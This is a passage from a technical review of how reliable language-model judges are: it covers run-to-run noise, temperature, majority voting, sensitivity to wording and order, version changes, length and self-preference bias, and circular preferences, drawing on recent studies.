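Even Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations, so close pairs and shuffled order are unlikely to fully explain Yagubyan's results. Consistency also depended on the task, as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were consistent when judging the coherence of summaries but very inconsistent when judging their fluency.

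Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude, on weak evidence, that switching off sampling hurts accuracy. If so, organisers would have to give up some accuracy to get repeatable verdicts. On the consistency labels, accuracy without sampling was 0.7 points lower for Llama, 0.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.2 for Qwen 3. None of these gaps is larger than the typical difference between sampled runs.

*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) tested more recent models from the large providers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The models scored a company chatbot's answers from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times each at temperatures of 0 and 1. Completeness scores varied the most. At temperature 1, Gemini was steady on most questions but switched between the lowest and highest scores on a few. At temperature 0, its variation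 nearly disappeared. The GPT models also became steadier, but the Claude models barely improved, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more at temperature 0 than at temperature 1.

So the same setting nearly solves the problem for one provider's model and does little for another's. Lau shows most of the results as charts and does not state the number of questions, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with Yagubyan's. Some of the variation may come from how replies were read rather than from the judging, because the models sometimes departed from the required format and the program reading their replies then recorded wrong or invalid scores. Those errors would affect an applicant just the same, but an organiser could fix them without changing the model.

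A ranking can stay accurate even when individual scores are noisy. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores still followed the intended order of the responses equally well at all three temperatures, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. But the responses came from three widely spaced levels, and averaging five calls removed much of the noise. A contest has neither advantage if it scores each entry only once and must separate first place from second.

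*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examines verdicts near a pass mark. It tests aisev, software from Japan's AI Safety Institute in which a model judge passes or fails another model's answers on safety. The software did not set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0, and disagreement on a single borderline item reached about 50% over 20 identical runs. Tamba then made 690 calls to models from two providers under several settings. Temperature zero reduced the flips, but one or two of the seven borderline items still changed even when Tamba restricted the model to the most likely token at each step. These results don't measure how often an average verdict flips, but they show that a pass or fail can depend on a default that nobody at the testing organisation chose.

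### The same legal question 20 times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested verdicts more like a court's, using 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that the tested models would not recognise the case. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then decided each case 20 times at temperature zero, reasoning step by step before naming the party that should win.

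Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers names a different winner. By that standard, Claude was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini on 50.4%. These percentages count questions rather than individual answers, so they may make the models sound less consistent than they are. A model with a 3.5% chance of departing from its usual answer on each call would be unstable on 51% of questions after 20 calls. GPT-4o and Gemini did have a disproportionate number of questions on which only a few of the 20 answers differed.

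The paper compares the models to a Virginia judge who lost a seat on the bench after settling a custody dispute with a coin toss. The comparison is a little harsh, because a legal expert who read pairs of opposite conclusions from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. In a case about free speech in advertising, the outcome depended on whether a restriction was broader than necessary, and each model sometimes found that it was and sometimes that it wasn't. Experienced judges had also disagreed on these questions. Still, this would be little comfort to a party who lost, since an equally sound analysis on another run would have gone the other way.

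Difficulty explains only part of the instability, because the models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected if the overlap were due to chance. Knowing that a question is hard for one model therefore only slightly helps predict whether another will be unstable on it.

Claude was unstable on about a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o, but its answers did not match the courts' more often. It agreed with the court's majority on 52.9% of calls, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o and 46.4% for Gemini. Cases this evenly balanced give no reason to expect high agreement, and a model that disagrees with a divided court is not necessarily wrong.

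### The newest models

Yagubyan, Haldar and Hockenmaier, Lau, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did not use any of today's strongest models as judges, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so their percentages are not estimates for those models. The closest evidence is the CV study by Ul Haq and colleagues, which found call noise in GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The older results are mixed on whether newer models are steadier. Qwen 3 was much steadier than Llama 3.1. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1, an early reasoning model whose temperature was fixed at 1, on 50 of their questions. It was unstable on 28% of them, probably fewer than GPT-4o at temperature zero. But in Yagubyan's comparison of pairs, GPT-4.1-mini was no steadier than the older GPT-4o-mini. An organiser who plans to use one of the newest models would do best to repeat a few hundred of its own calls and count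 how often the verdict changes.

### Majority voting

The usual remedy for call noise is to run the judge several times and take the most common verdict. Suppose that one call favours the better of two entries with probability $p$, that the calls are independent and that the judge cannot call a tie. For an odd number of calls $n$, the better entry wins the vote with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

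The formula adds up the probabilities of every result in which the better entry gets more than half the votes. If one call favours the better entry 70% of the time, a majority of 11 calls favours it 92% of the time. But if that entry is written plainly and the judge is biased towards ornate prose, one call might favour it only 40% of the time, and a majority of 11 calls would then favour it only 25% of the time.

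| Calls in the vote | One call right 70% of the time | One call right 55% of the time | One call right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 57% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 63% | 25% |
| 25 | 98% | 69% | 15% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 84% | 2% |

Voting reduces noise by amplifying whatever the judge already tends to prefer, so verdicts become more repeatable whether that preference is right or wrong. For the plainly written entry, two single calls agree 52% of the time, and two separate votes of 11 calls agree 63% of the time. An organiser who checked only repeatability would count this as progress, even though the better entry now loses more often.

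Taking the majority verdict of repeated calls can lower accuracy even when the judge is right more often than not on average. If one call is right 90% of the time on half of a contest's pairs and 40% of the time on the other half, it is right 65% of the time overall. Accuracy falls to 62% with a majority of 11 calls. With 101 calls it falls to 51%, because the majority is then almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second.

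In Haldar and Hockenmaier's results, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy on the consistency labels from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3. These figures average the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries so that the more common label does not dominate. If each model had been equally likely to err on every summary, the formula would predict about 63% for Llama and 89% for Qwen. Llama achieved roughly half of the predicted gain, and Qwen about an eighth. That fits their self-agreement, since many of Llama's errors were noise that a vote could cancel, whereas Qwen mostly repeated its errors.

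Yagubyan also recommends repeated calls, and calculates that a majority vote of 11 calls matches the majority verdict of all 50 calls 95% of the time on average, compared with 86.6% for a single call. The paper describes the remaining cases as "incorrect", but they are only departures from the judge's own majority, which may not have picked the better answer. The number of calls needed also varies widely between pairs. Three calls were enough to reach 95% on the steadier ones, while even 50 were not enough on the 15 least steady tasks. Similarly, the formula implies that if one call is right 55% of the time, the organiser needs about 270 calls for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

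Setting the temperature to zero can have much the same effect as taking a vote over thousands of calls at temperature 1. At temperature zero, a judge that returns only a verdict, with no reasoning, always gives its most likely verdict, which would also win the vote. If such a judge wrongly rejects an applicant on 60% of calls at temperature 1, the applicant has a 40% chance of getting through on a single call at that temperature and practically none at temperature zero. For a judge that reasons first, the two methods can differ, because choosing the most likely next word at each step doesn't always lead to the most common verdict.

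## Effects of order, wording and model version

Testers have to vary the order, the wording and the model version deliberately, because repeating the same call cannot show whether changing any of them would have produced a different winner.

### Measuring the effects

A tester can check for an order effect by showing the judge two entries, swapping them, and seeing whether the same entry wins both times. To check for a wording effect, the tester keeps the entries in place and rephrases the instruction. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) provides sets of instructions for this purpose, including the pair "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Both instructions allow the same two answers, and "yes" means the same thing in each.

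Some verdicts would change even without the rewording, because of call noise. The tester therefore also sends each instruction a second time, unchanged, and subtracts one rate of agreement from the other:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{reworded}} - A_{\text{repeated}}$$

If a judge gives the same verdict on 97% of items when the instruction is repeated and on 91% when it is reworded, the rewording has reduced agreement by 6 percentage points.

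The subtraction can make a noisy judge look insensitive to wording. Suppose a judge answers "yes" on 90% of calls under one wording and 10% under another. Two calls with the same wording agree 82% of the time and two calls with different wordings agree 18% of the time, so the measured effect of rewording is 64 points. If more noise pulls the two "yes" rates to 60% and 40%, agreement is 52% and 48%, and the measured effect is only 4 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw something like this when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, software that here gave the model items in batches of fifty. On one task, the measured effect fell from 20.6 points to 12.4, although the judge had become less consistent in every way and its agreement on repeated instructions had dropped from 99.8% to 68.4%. For this reason, they do not interpret results from a judge that agrees with itself on less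 than 90% of repeats.

### What rewording costs

JudgeSense has 880 items from four collections that people had already labelled. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each item to 25 judges under two wordings. They set the temperature to zero for all but one judge, which did not accept the setting. The table gives the average loss of agreement after subtracting the loss on repeats.

| Task | Items | Possible answers | Agreement lost to rewording |
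|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Say whether a statement is correct | 250 | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 130 | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 250 | A or B | 3.4 points |

Ratings were the least stable mainly because a five-point scale has more boundaries to cross. When the researchers counted 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the loss on coherence fell from 18.1 points to 7.4, which is still the largest of the four but not by much. Most of the changes were of a single point, but even a one-point change alters an entrant's result if the pass mark lies between the two scores.

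The small losses in agreement on two-way choices may slightly understate how much rewording affects the judges. If rewording turns a strong preference for A into a weak one, the answer is still A and counts as perfect agreement, whereas the same shift on a five-point scale could turn a 5 into a 4.

The judges also differed widely from one another. On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B lost 33 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6. The researchers could compare model sizes in only one family, Qwen3, where models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) showed no consistent improvement with size.

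Two of the four results became weaker once the researchers took account of who had made the judges. The 25 models come from eight companies, and seven of them from Alibaba alone. Models from one company share training data and methods, so seven of them with the same weakness are not seven independent pieces of evidence. Bellibatlu and colleagues had decided that a loss of less than 2 points would not matter in practice. With the judges grouped by company, they could still conclude that the loss exceeds 2 points for coherence and for factual correctness, but no longer for the two tasks that involve choosing between A and B. Those losses are still distinguishable from zero. The data just can't rule out that they are too small to matter. (The researchers set the 2-point threshold after seeing the first judge's results, so it deserves less weight than one fixed in advance.)

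The researchers adopted the grouping because of problems in an earlier version of the benchmark, which they withdrew after review. They had written its 75 items into the program themselves but described them as taken from published benchmarks. The correct entry always came first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfect. One instruction asked whether a response contained errors, so answering "no" to it meant the same as answering "yes" elsewhere, but the scoring treated a judge that understood both questions as contradicting itself. The earlier version also tested only three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. With 25 judges, the task and the choice of judge matter about equally.

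The new version also has gaps. It includes no OpenAI models and few of the largest models from other developers. Independent readers did not check that the paired instructions ask for the same judgment, although "factually correct" and "accurate" mean nearly the same thing.

### Is the sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

Older research reports much larger effects. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which changing only the format moved a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points, and others in which judges favoured whichever entry came first, especially when the two were close in quality. Testers started to swap entries and vary instructions because of these results, but the models studied are long out of date.

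They may also have exaggerated the problem at the time. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity came from the way researchers scored the answers. A program that looks for exact wording marks a correct answer wrong if a new instruction leads the model to phrase it differently. Another common method ignores the model's reply and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. With this second method, the measured accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across twelve wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judge read the replies instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

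That is strong evidence about the older figures, but weaker evidence on whether a judge's own verdicts are stable. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions given to the model answering the questions, and used another model to mark the answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that they study the model that marks the answers. If using a model judge removes the sensitivity from a benchmark, researchers still have to measure the judge's own sensitivity.

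Individual results can also change while the average stays steady. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of the answers, and on 73% of the questions the model was either right under all twelve wordings or wrong under all twelve. On the other 27%, at least one wording changed the result. A researcher measuring a model's overall accuracy can ignore these changes because they mostly cancel out, but for an applicant with one CV, a different wording could change the decision.

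The objection applies to part of JudgeSense, because the benchmark counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement. On the relevance task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable replies to 33% of calls under one set of wordings and 12% under the other, so its large measured loss there was partly due to format. It also refused to answer a quarter of the relevance calls, which were about medical research. JudgeSense leaves the model's relevance result out of its averages. On coherence, where the losses were largest, no judge gave unreadable replies to more than 0.8% of calls, so such replies cannot explain those losses.

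### Splitting disagreement into four parts

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) opens with two judges that each choose entry A half the time. The first effectively chooses at random on every call. The second always gives the same answer to a given instruction, but half of all reasonable instructions lead it to A and the other half to B. The paper starts with this pair because the usual summary, the share of verdicts for A, is identical for both. Rerunning the call reveals the first judge's inconsistency but not the second's, which appears when the instruction is reworded.

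To separate such cases, Feng and colleagues gave judges every combination of wording and order several times, and recorded which entry won regardless of its position. They then split the total disagreement into four parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{call}} + U_{\text{wording}} + U_{\text{order}} + U_{\text{interaction}}$$

The total is the probability that two calls on the same pair of entries disagree when each call's wording and order are picked at random. The call part is the probability that they disagree when both use the same wording and order. The wording part measures how far the verdicts differ between wordings after averaging over both orders, and the order part measures how far they differ between orders after averaging over wordings. The interaction part is the remainder, which arises when the effect of order depends on the wording. If a judge always chose the entry listed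 first under one instruction and the entry listed second under another, all of its disagreement would be interaction.

With only a few calls for each combination, chance differences between wordings look like real ones. Feng and colleagues showed this by giving a Qwen model exactly the same instruction under six different hidden labels. The true wording effect was zero, but with two calls for each combination the ordinary calculation gave 0.041. Their correction, which compares agreement between separate calls much as JudgeSense does, lowered the estimate to −0.005. A corrected estimate can fall slightly below zero when the true value is about zero. The correction also changed which judge appeared more sensitive to the instruction. Qwen3.6 fell from 0.025 to 0.005, below Gemma 3, which fell from 0.019 to 0.018.

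The full study covers more than a million judgments from six judges on three benchmarks. In the comparison below, four of the judges evaluated the same 50 pairs at temperature 1, using one instruction in six layouts with different headings and separators.

| Judge | Call | Wording or layout | Order | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.191 | 0.005 | 0.047 | 0.007 | 0.250 |
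| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.080 | −0.001 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.110 | 0.017 | 0.160 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.165 |

Call noise accounts for 76% of the disagreement in Qwen and 88% in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. In Gemma 3, order accounts for 69%. Order is also the largest source in Haiku, but its lead over call noise is small and might reverse with another set of pairs. Repeating each call would therefore remove most of the disagreement in Qwen but hardly any in Gemma, where every pair needs to be presented in both orders.

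The part due to wording stayed small at temperature 1, even when the researchers replaced the layouts with 24 real rewordings. It was at most 0.014 for the five judges in that comparison, except in one test where most of Haiku's replies were unreadable.

The balance can also shift when the same model is used differently. Adding worked examples to Qwen's instruction nearly eliminated the wording part but raised the order part from 0.098 to 0.167. Letting Gemma 4 reason before answering raised call noise from 0.013 to 0.093.

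### Why a lower temperature can make wording matter more

The most striking result in the study comes from lowering the temperature, which Feng and colleagues call cooling. They gave Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 the same 40 pairs of entries with 48 wordings, both orders and four calls for each combination, and did this at temperatures of 1, 0.2 and 0. These are the results for Qwen at the two ends:

| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
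|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Wording | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Order | 0.055 | 0.178 |
| Interaction | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| Total | 0.430 | 0.290 |

Lowering the temperature reduced total disagreement by about a third, but two organisers who each picked a wording and an order at random would still get different verdicts 29% of the time. An organiser who tested only by rerunning might reasonably think the problem was solved, because disagreement between reruns fell from 35% to less than 1%. The lower temperature also made the part of the disagreement due to wording almost five times as large and the part due to order three times as large.

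A small model in the paper explains how this can happen. Take two wordings that pull the judge slightly in opposite directions. Under the first, "shortlist" has a raw score higher than "reject" by an amount $a$, and under the second it is lower by the same amount. At temperature $T$, the two parts are

$$U_{\text{wording}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh^2\!\left(\frac{a}{2T}\right), \qquad U_{\text{call}} = \frac{1}{2\cosh^2\!\left(a/2T\right)}$$

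The wording part and the call part always add up to one half. As the temperature falls, the wording part rises towards one half and the call part shrinks towards zero. The numbers below use a gap of 0.4, the same as the gap between "shortlist" and "reject" in the earlier sampling example.

| Temperature | Shortlisted under first wording | Shortlisted under second wording | Call | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
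| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |

The judge's underlying preferences are the same in every row. At temperature 1, the applicant has a fair chance under either wording, though the choice of wording changes that chance by 20 points. Near temperature zero, the wording determines the result. The applicant's luck then depends on which instruction somebody at the company wrote instead of on random variation between calls, and rerunning the same instruction won't reveal this.

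This happens only when the wordings favour different verdicts. If both favour "shortlist", one by 0.4 and the other by 1.2, the applicant gets through on 60% of calls under the first and 77% under the second at temperature 1. As the temperature nears zero, both figures approach 100% and the difference disappears. Lowering the temperature can therefore raise or lower the effect of wording, depending on how many entries are close enough for a rephrasing to change the favoured verdict. In Gemma 4, which had little call noise to begin with, the wording part rose only from 0.019 to 0.033. Feng and colleagues found increases in both models again on 320 new items and with 24 new wordings. However, they tested lower temperatures only on these two mid-sized open models, both with reasoning switched off.

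Lowering the temperature can also turn a slight preference for the first position into a consistent one. Feng and colleagues took votes of four calls each, using two wordings in both orders. Lowering Qwen's temperature raised the share of votes that tied two against two from 19% to 39%. Five sets of votes at temperature zero produced 929 such ties, and in 905 of them all four calls chose whichever entry came first.

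Balancing the order in this way removes the advantage of going first, but the organiser still has to decide how to count ties. That choice affects whether cooling seems worthwhile. Cooling lowered the share of correct verdicts by an estimated 1.9 points when ties counted as no decision, but raised it by an estimated 8.0 points when a coin toss settled each tie. Both estimates are uncertain, but the difference between them is less so, because both rules were applied to the same votes.

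### Replacing the judge

A larger or newer model is not necessarily a more accurate judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a July 2026 audit by Yang, Hou and Yang, compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a clear gain in accuracy, and only on two of the benchmarks. There was no clear gain from one MiniMax release to the next.

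Order effects were smaller in the stronger judges. When Yang and colleagues swapped the entries, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32% of pairs, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax releases. The newest MiniMax release, M2.7, was near the top of that range at 14.7%. They used a temperature of 0.1 and did not subtract the disagreement that occurs on identical input, so a little of this may be random variation between calls.

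Two judges with equal accuracy can still choose different winners, since they may be wrong about different entries. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals, then compared the top 30% under each version. Moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 changed 37% of the selection, compared with 39% from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 and 59% from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2.

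Only part of that turnover is due to the new version, because at the temperature used, 0.6, running the same version twice also changes the selection. The change of version added an estimated 12 percentage points to the turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Most of the turnover for Qwen and Mistral would therefore have happened on a rerun of the same version, while nearly all of Gemma's came from the new version.

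The Mistral upgrade caused a different problem. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so most of the places in its top 30% had to go to proposals that were tied with many others. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the clean ones. Changing the temperature did not help. Rephrasing the instruction without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in scores, but made no difference to the old version. An instruction that works well with one version may fail with the next, and an organiser who read a few of the justifications would probably not notice.

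A new version can also be stricter or more lenient overall. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points, while replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. The correlation between Sonnet's marks and the human marks rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, because a shift that affects every essay equally doesn't change the correlation. Such a shift is harmless in a contest where one version marks all the entries, but it matters a great deal if the pass mark is fixed or the model is upgraded while applications are still arriving.

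If the shift is uniform, an organiser can correct it by comparing both versions on a sample and adjusting the marks. Adjusting Sonnet 4.6's marks using 100 human-marked essays removed almost all of the 133-point drop on average. Such an adjustment cannot repair a change in how the judge ranks the entries. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on the weakest research proposals and more generous to the strongest. Zhang and Yang could not undo this with any single formula for converting old scores into new ones. In such cases, they advise keeping the old judge or scoring everything again.

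Keeping the old judge is not always possible. The provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from general use while Sunkavalli was still collecting data, so that model marked the Portuguese essays but not the English ones. Even a dated version may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on how judges influence the AI agents they evaluate. With one dated version of GPT-4o as the judge, the influence was strong in all eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update. Eight results of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the experiment's software, so this single case is weak evidence about how often providers change models without notice.

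An organiser can detect both kinds of change by keeping a fixed set of entries and having the judge rescore them from time to time. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a 19-point drop between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays.

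## Whether stable verdicts follow quality

Averaging many calls, showing every pair in both orders and keeping the same model version do not remove the judge's stable preferences, which may or may not follow merit. To find out, testers need to compare its verdicts with something outside the judge, such as human marks or deliberate changes to the entries' merit.

### Agreement with outside labels

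Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare summaries that eight systems had each written of the same 30 articles. Three people had already rated the summaries. On coherence, GPT-4o-mini's ranking of the eight systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.71 with the human ranking. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.71 means that the rankings agreed on 24 of the 28 pairs. Mistral Small 3.1 had a tau of 0.07, which means it agreed with the human ranking on 15 pairs, close to the 14 expected by chance.

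Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tested judges on pairs of chatbot answers whose labels people had checked. The judges matched the label on 72% to 80% of pairs. This is hard to compare with 15 out of 28, because a guess is right half the time when there are two possible answers and a third of the time when there are three. The last column below corrects for this as kappa does, assuming that every answer is equally likely by chance.

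| Task | Study | Agreement with the label | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank eight systems by the coherence of their summaries | Gupta and Kumar | 15 to 24 of 28 pairs | 0.07 to 0.71 |
| Choose the better chatbot answer, or a tie | Wang and colleagues | 72% to 80% | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Label a summary consistent or inconsistent | Haldar and Hockenmaier | 59% to 79% | 0.18 to 0.59 |
| Name the winner of an appeal that divided the court | Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | 46% to 54% | About 0 |

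Most of these judges respond to something that people also value, though how closely they track it depends on the task and the model. There is no sign that they do so on evenly balanced appeals. The models all date from 2024 and 2025.

Gupta and Kumar also had the models score each summary from 1 to 5, and calculated how wide a range around the score had to be to include the human score at least 90% of the time. For relevance, the range averaged about three of the five points. For fluency, it covered almost the whole scale, so the model's score was almost useless for predicting the human one. They attribute this to nearly all the summaries being fluent, which left the judges little to distinguish. But a judge that gave every fluent summary a 5 would have matched people almost every time. The fluency ranges would be this wide only if at least one in ten of the model's scores was two or more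 points away from the human score.

They recommend trusting a verdict when its range is narrow and sending it to a person when the range is wide. But their method adds the same margin to every score a judge gives on one criterion, so the width changes only when the range is cut off at the end of the scale. With a margin of one point, a score of 3 covers 2 to 4, and a score of 5 covers only 4 and 5. The width therefore adds no information about an individual entry beyond its score.

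### Length, style and self-preference

A judge's agreement with human raters does not show why it agrees. The imaginary judge that prefers longer answers would also agree with them fairly often, especially if they liked long answers too.

An experiment that Wang and colleagues designed for another purpose suggests how much length can matter. They trained two small models to write better answers, and GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. The benchmark reports each trained model's win rate and an estimate of what that rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

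| Model | Plain win rate before and after training | Gain | Length-controlled win rate before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% to 24.2% | 16.2 points | 11.2% to 20.5% | 9.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% to 18.8% | 10.7 points | 11.9% to 18.5% | 6.6 points |

Correcting for length removes around 40% of the apparent improvement. Training seems to have made the answers both longer and better, and GPT-4o seems to have rewarded both. The correction may go too far, since longer answers sometimes contain more useful information. Even so, anyone looking only at the plain win rates would have overestimated the improvement.

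The effect of style is harder to separate from merit. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models play jurors and measured how their severity scores changed with the emotion and remorse in a defendant's statement. It also measured the fit between the defendant's background and the political ideology assigned to the juror. The simulated jurors responded to these factors in ways that resembled findings about human juries, though heavier rhetoric could also prompt distrust. Remorse may be a legitimate reason for a lighter sentence, but a match between the juror's politics and the defendant's background is not. A defendant whose background fit poorly with the juror's politics could get the same harsh verdict on every call.

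Self-preference means that a model favours text it wrote itself. Gupta and Kumar list it as a known bias, along with a preference for longer text, but the research they cite on such biases is mostly from 2023 and gives little evidence of how strong they are in current models. A high win rate for a model's own text does not establish self-preference, because the text may be better. A tester would need pairs of texts that people consider equally good, one written by the judge's model and one by another, to see which the judge chose. Repeating the same comparison would not reveal the bias either. When Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini compare its own answers with GPT-4o's, a constant bias towards its own writing would have lowered the flip rate. A strong self-preference would give an advantage to applicants who draft their CVs with the model the employer uses.

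### Circular preferences

Suppose a judge chooses essay A over B, B over C, and C over A. No single scale of merit fits all three verdicts, so the organiser can know that at least one is wrong without knowing which essay is best. In a knockout contest, the essay that sat out the first round would win. If A meets B first, for example, A goes through and then loses to C.

Call noise can create such a cycle when the essays are nearly equal. A judge with no call noise can also create one if it compares A with B mainly on style, B with C on evidence, and C with A on originality, and that cycle will recur on every rerun. Combining several judges' rankings can also produce a cycle, as Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. If one judge ranks the essays A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, each judge is coherent, yet a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to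 A.

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Gupta and Kumar counted the cycles in their judges' verdicts. If the verdicts were random, 25% of groups of three summaries would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular. The observed rates averaged between 0.8% and 4.1%, depending on the judge and the criterion. Yet between 33% and 67% of the articles had at least one cycle among their summaries.

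Gupta and Kumar argue that the low averages hide widespread inconsistency. Even a low average rate would leave many articles with at least one cycle, because eight summaries make 56 groups of three and each group could be circular. If cycles occurred at random at Llama 3.1's rate of 0.8%, about 36% of articles would have at least one, close to the observed 33%. The worst articles are more worrying. On one of them, 17 of Mistral Small's 56 groups were circular, though the judge averaged 4.1% on the same criterion. The maximum for eight summaries is 20, so those verdicts contained hardly any ranking.

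An organiser can repair cycles by finding the ranking that overrules the fewest verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures incoherence by the number of verdicts that would have to change, so the cycle among A, B and C scores 1. Gupta and Kumar compared this kind of repair with counting wins. The repair moved Llama's ranking of the eight systems one pair closer to the human ranking and GPT-4o-mini's one pair further away, and it did not change how well the other two judges agreed with the human ranking.

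The absence of cycles is only weak evidence that a judge is tracking quality, although a cycle does prove that something is wrong. A judge that always picks the longer essay produces no cycles if the essays all differ in length. A judge that always picks the first essay also produces none if the software always presents the essays in the same order. On coherence, Mistral Small avoided cycles in about 96% of groups, but its ranking bore almost no relation to the human one.

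### When scores and comparisons conflict

A judge can also contradict itself by scoring essay A higher than essay B but choosing B in a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues checked for such conflicts in 10,800 pairs of chatbot answers, scored from 1 to 5. They found conflicts in 23% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o, 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37% for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. An organiser who switched from scoring to comparing could therefore get a different result on roughly a quarter or more of the pairs.

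Those rates include some disagreements that are not really contradictions. If two answers both get a 4 and the judge then prefers one of them, Wang and colleagues count a conflict. But a five-point scale cannot record small differences, and a careful human marker would routinely do the same. It is much more serious when a lower-scoring answer beats a higher-scoring one, and the reported rate combines both kinds of conflict.

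The same problem affects their figures for circular preferences, most of which come from ties. They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. If A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, they count a violation. Yet a judge using a single scale of merit can easily produce this pattern. Suppose three essays deserve 76, 73 and 70, and the judge can detect only differences of 5 points or more. It can separate the first essay from the third, but cannot separate either from the second. Their rates of 15% to 55% are also for groups of five answers, in which any of ten sets of three can cause a violation, so they are not comparable with the 0.8% to 4.1% in the other study.

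Wang and colleagues' method, TrustJudge, uses the probabilities behind a verdict as well as the verdict itself. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. TrustJudge uses such averages, on a finer scale. When it compares two answers, it adds the probabilities from both orders in which the answers can be shown.

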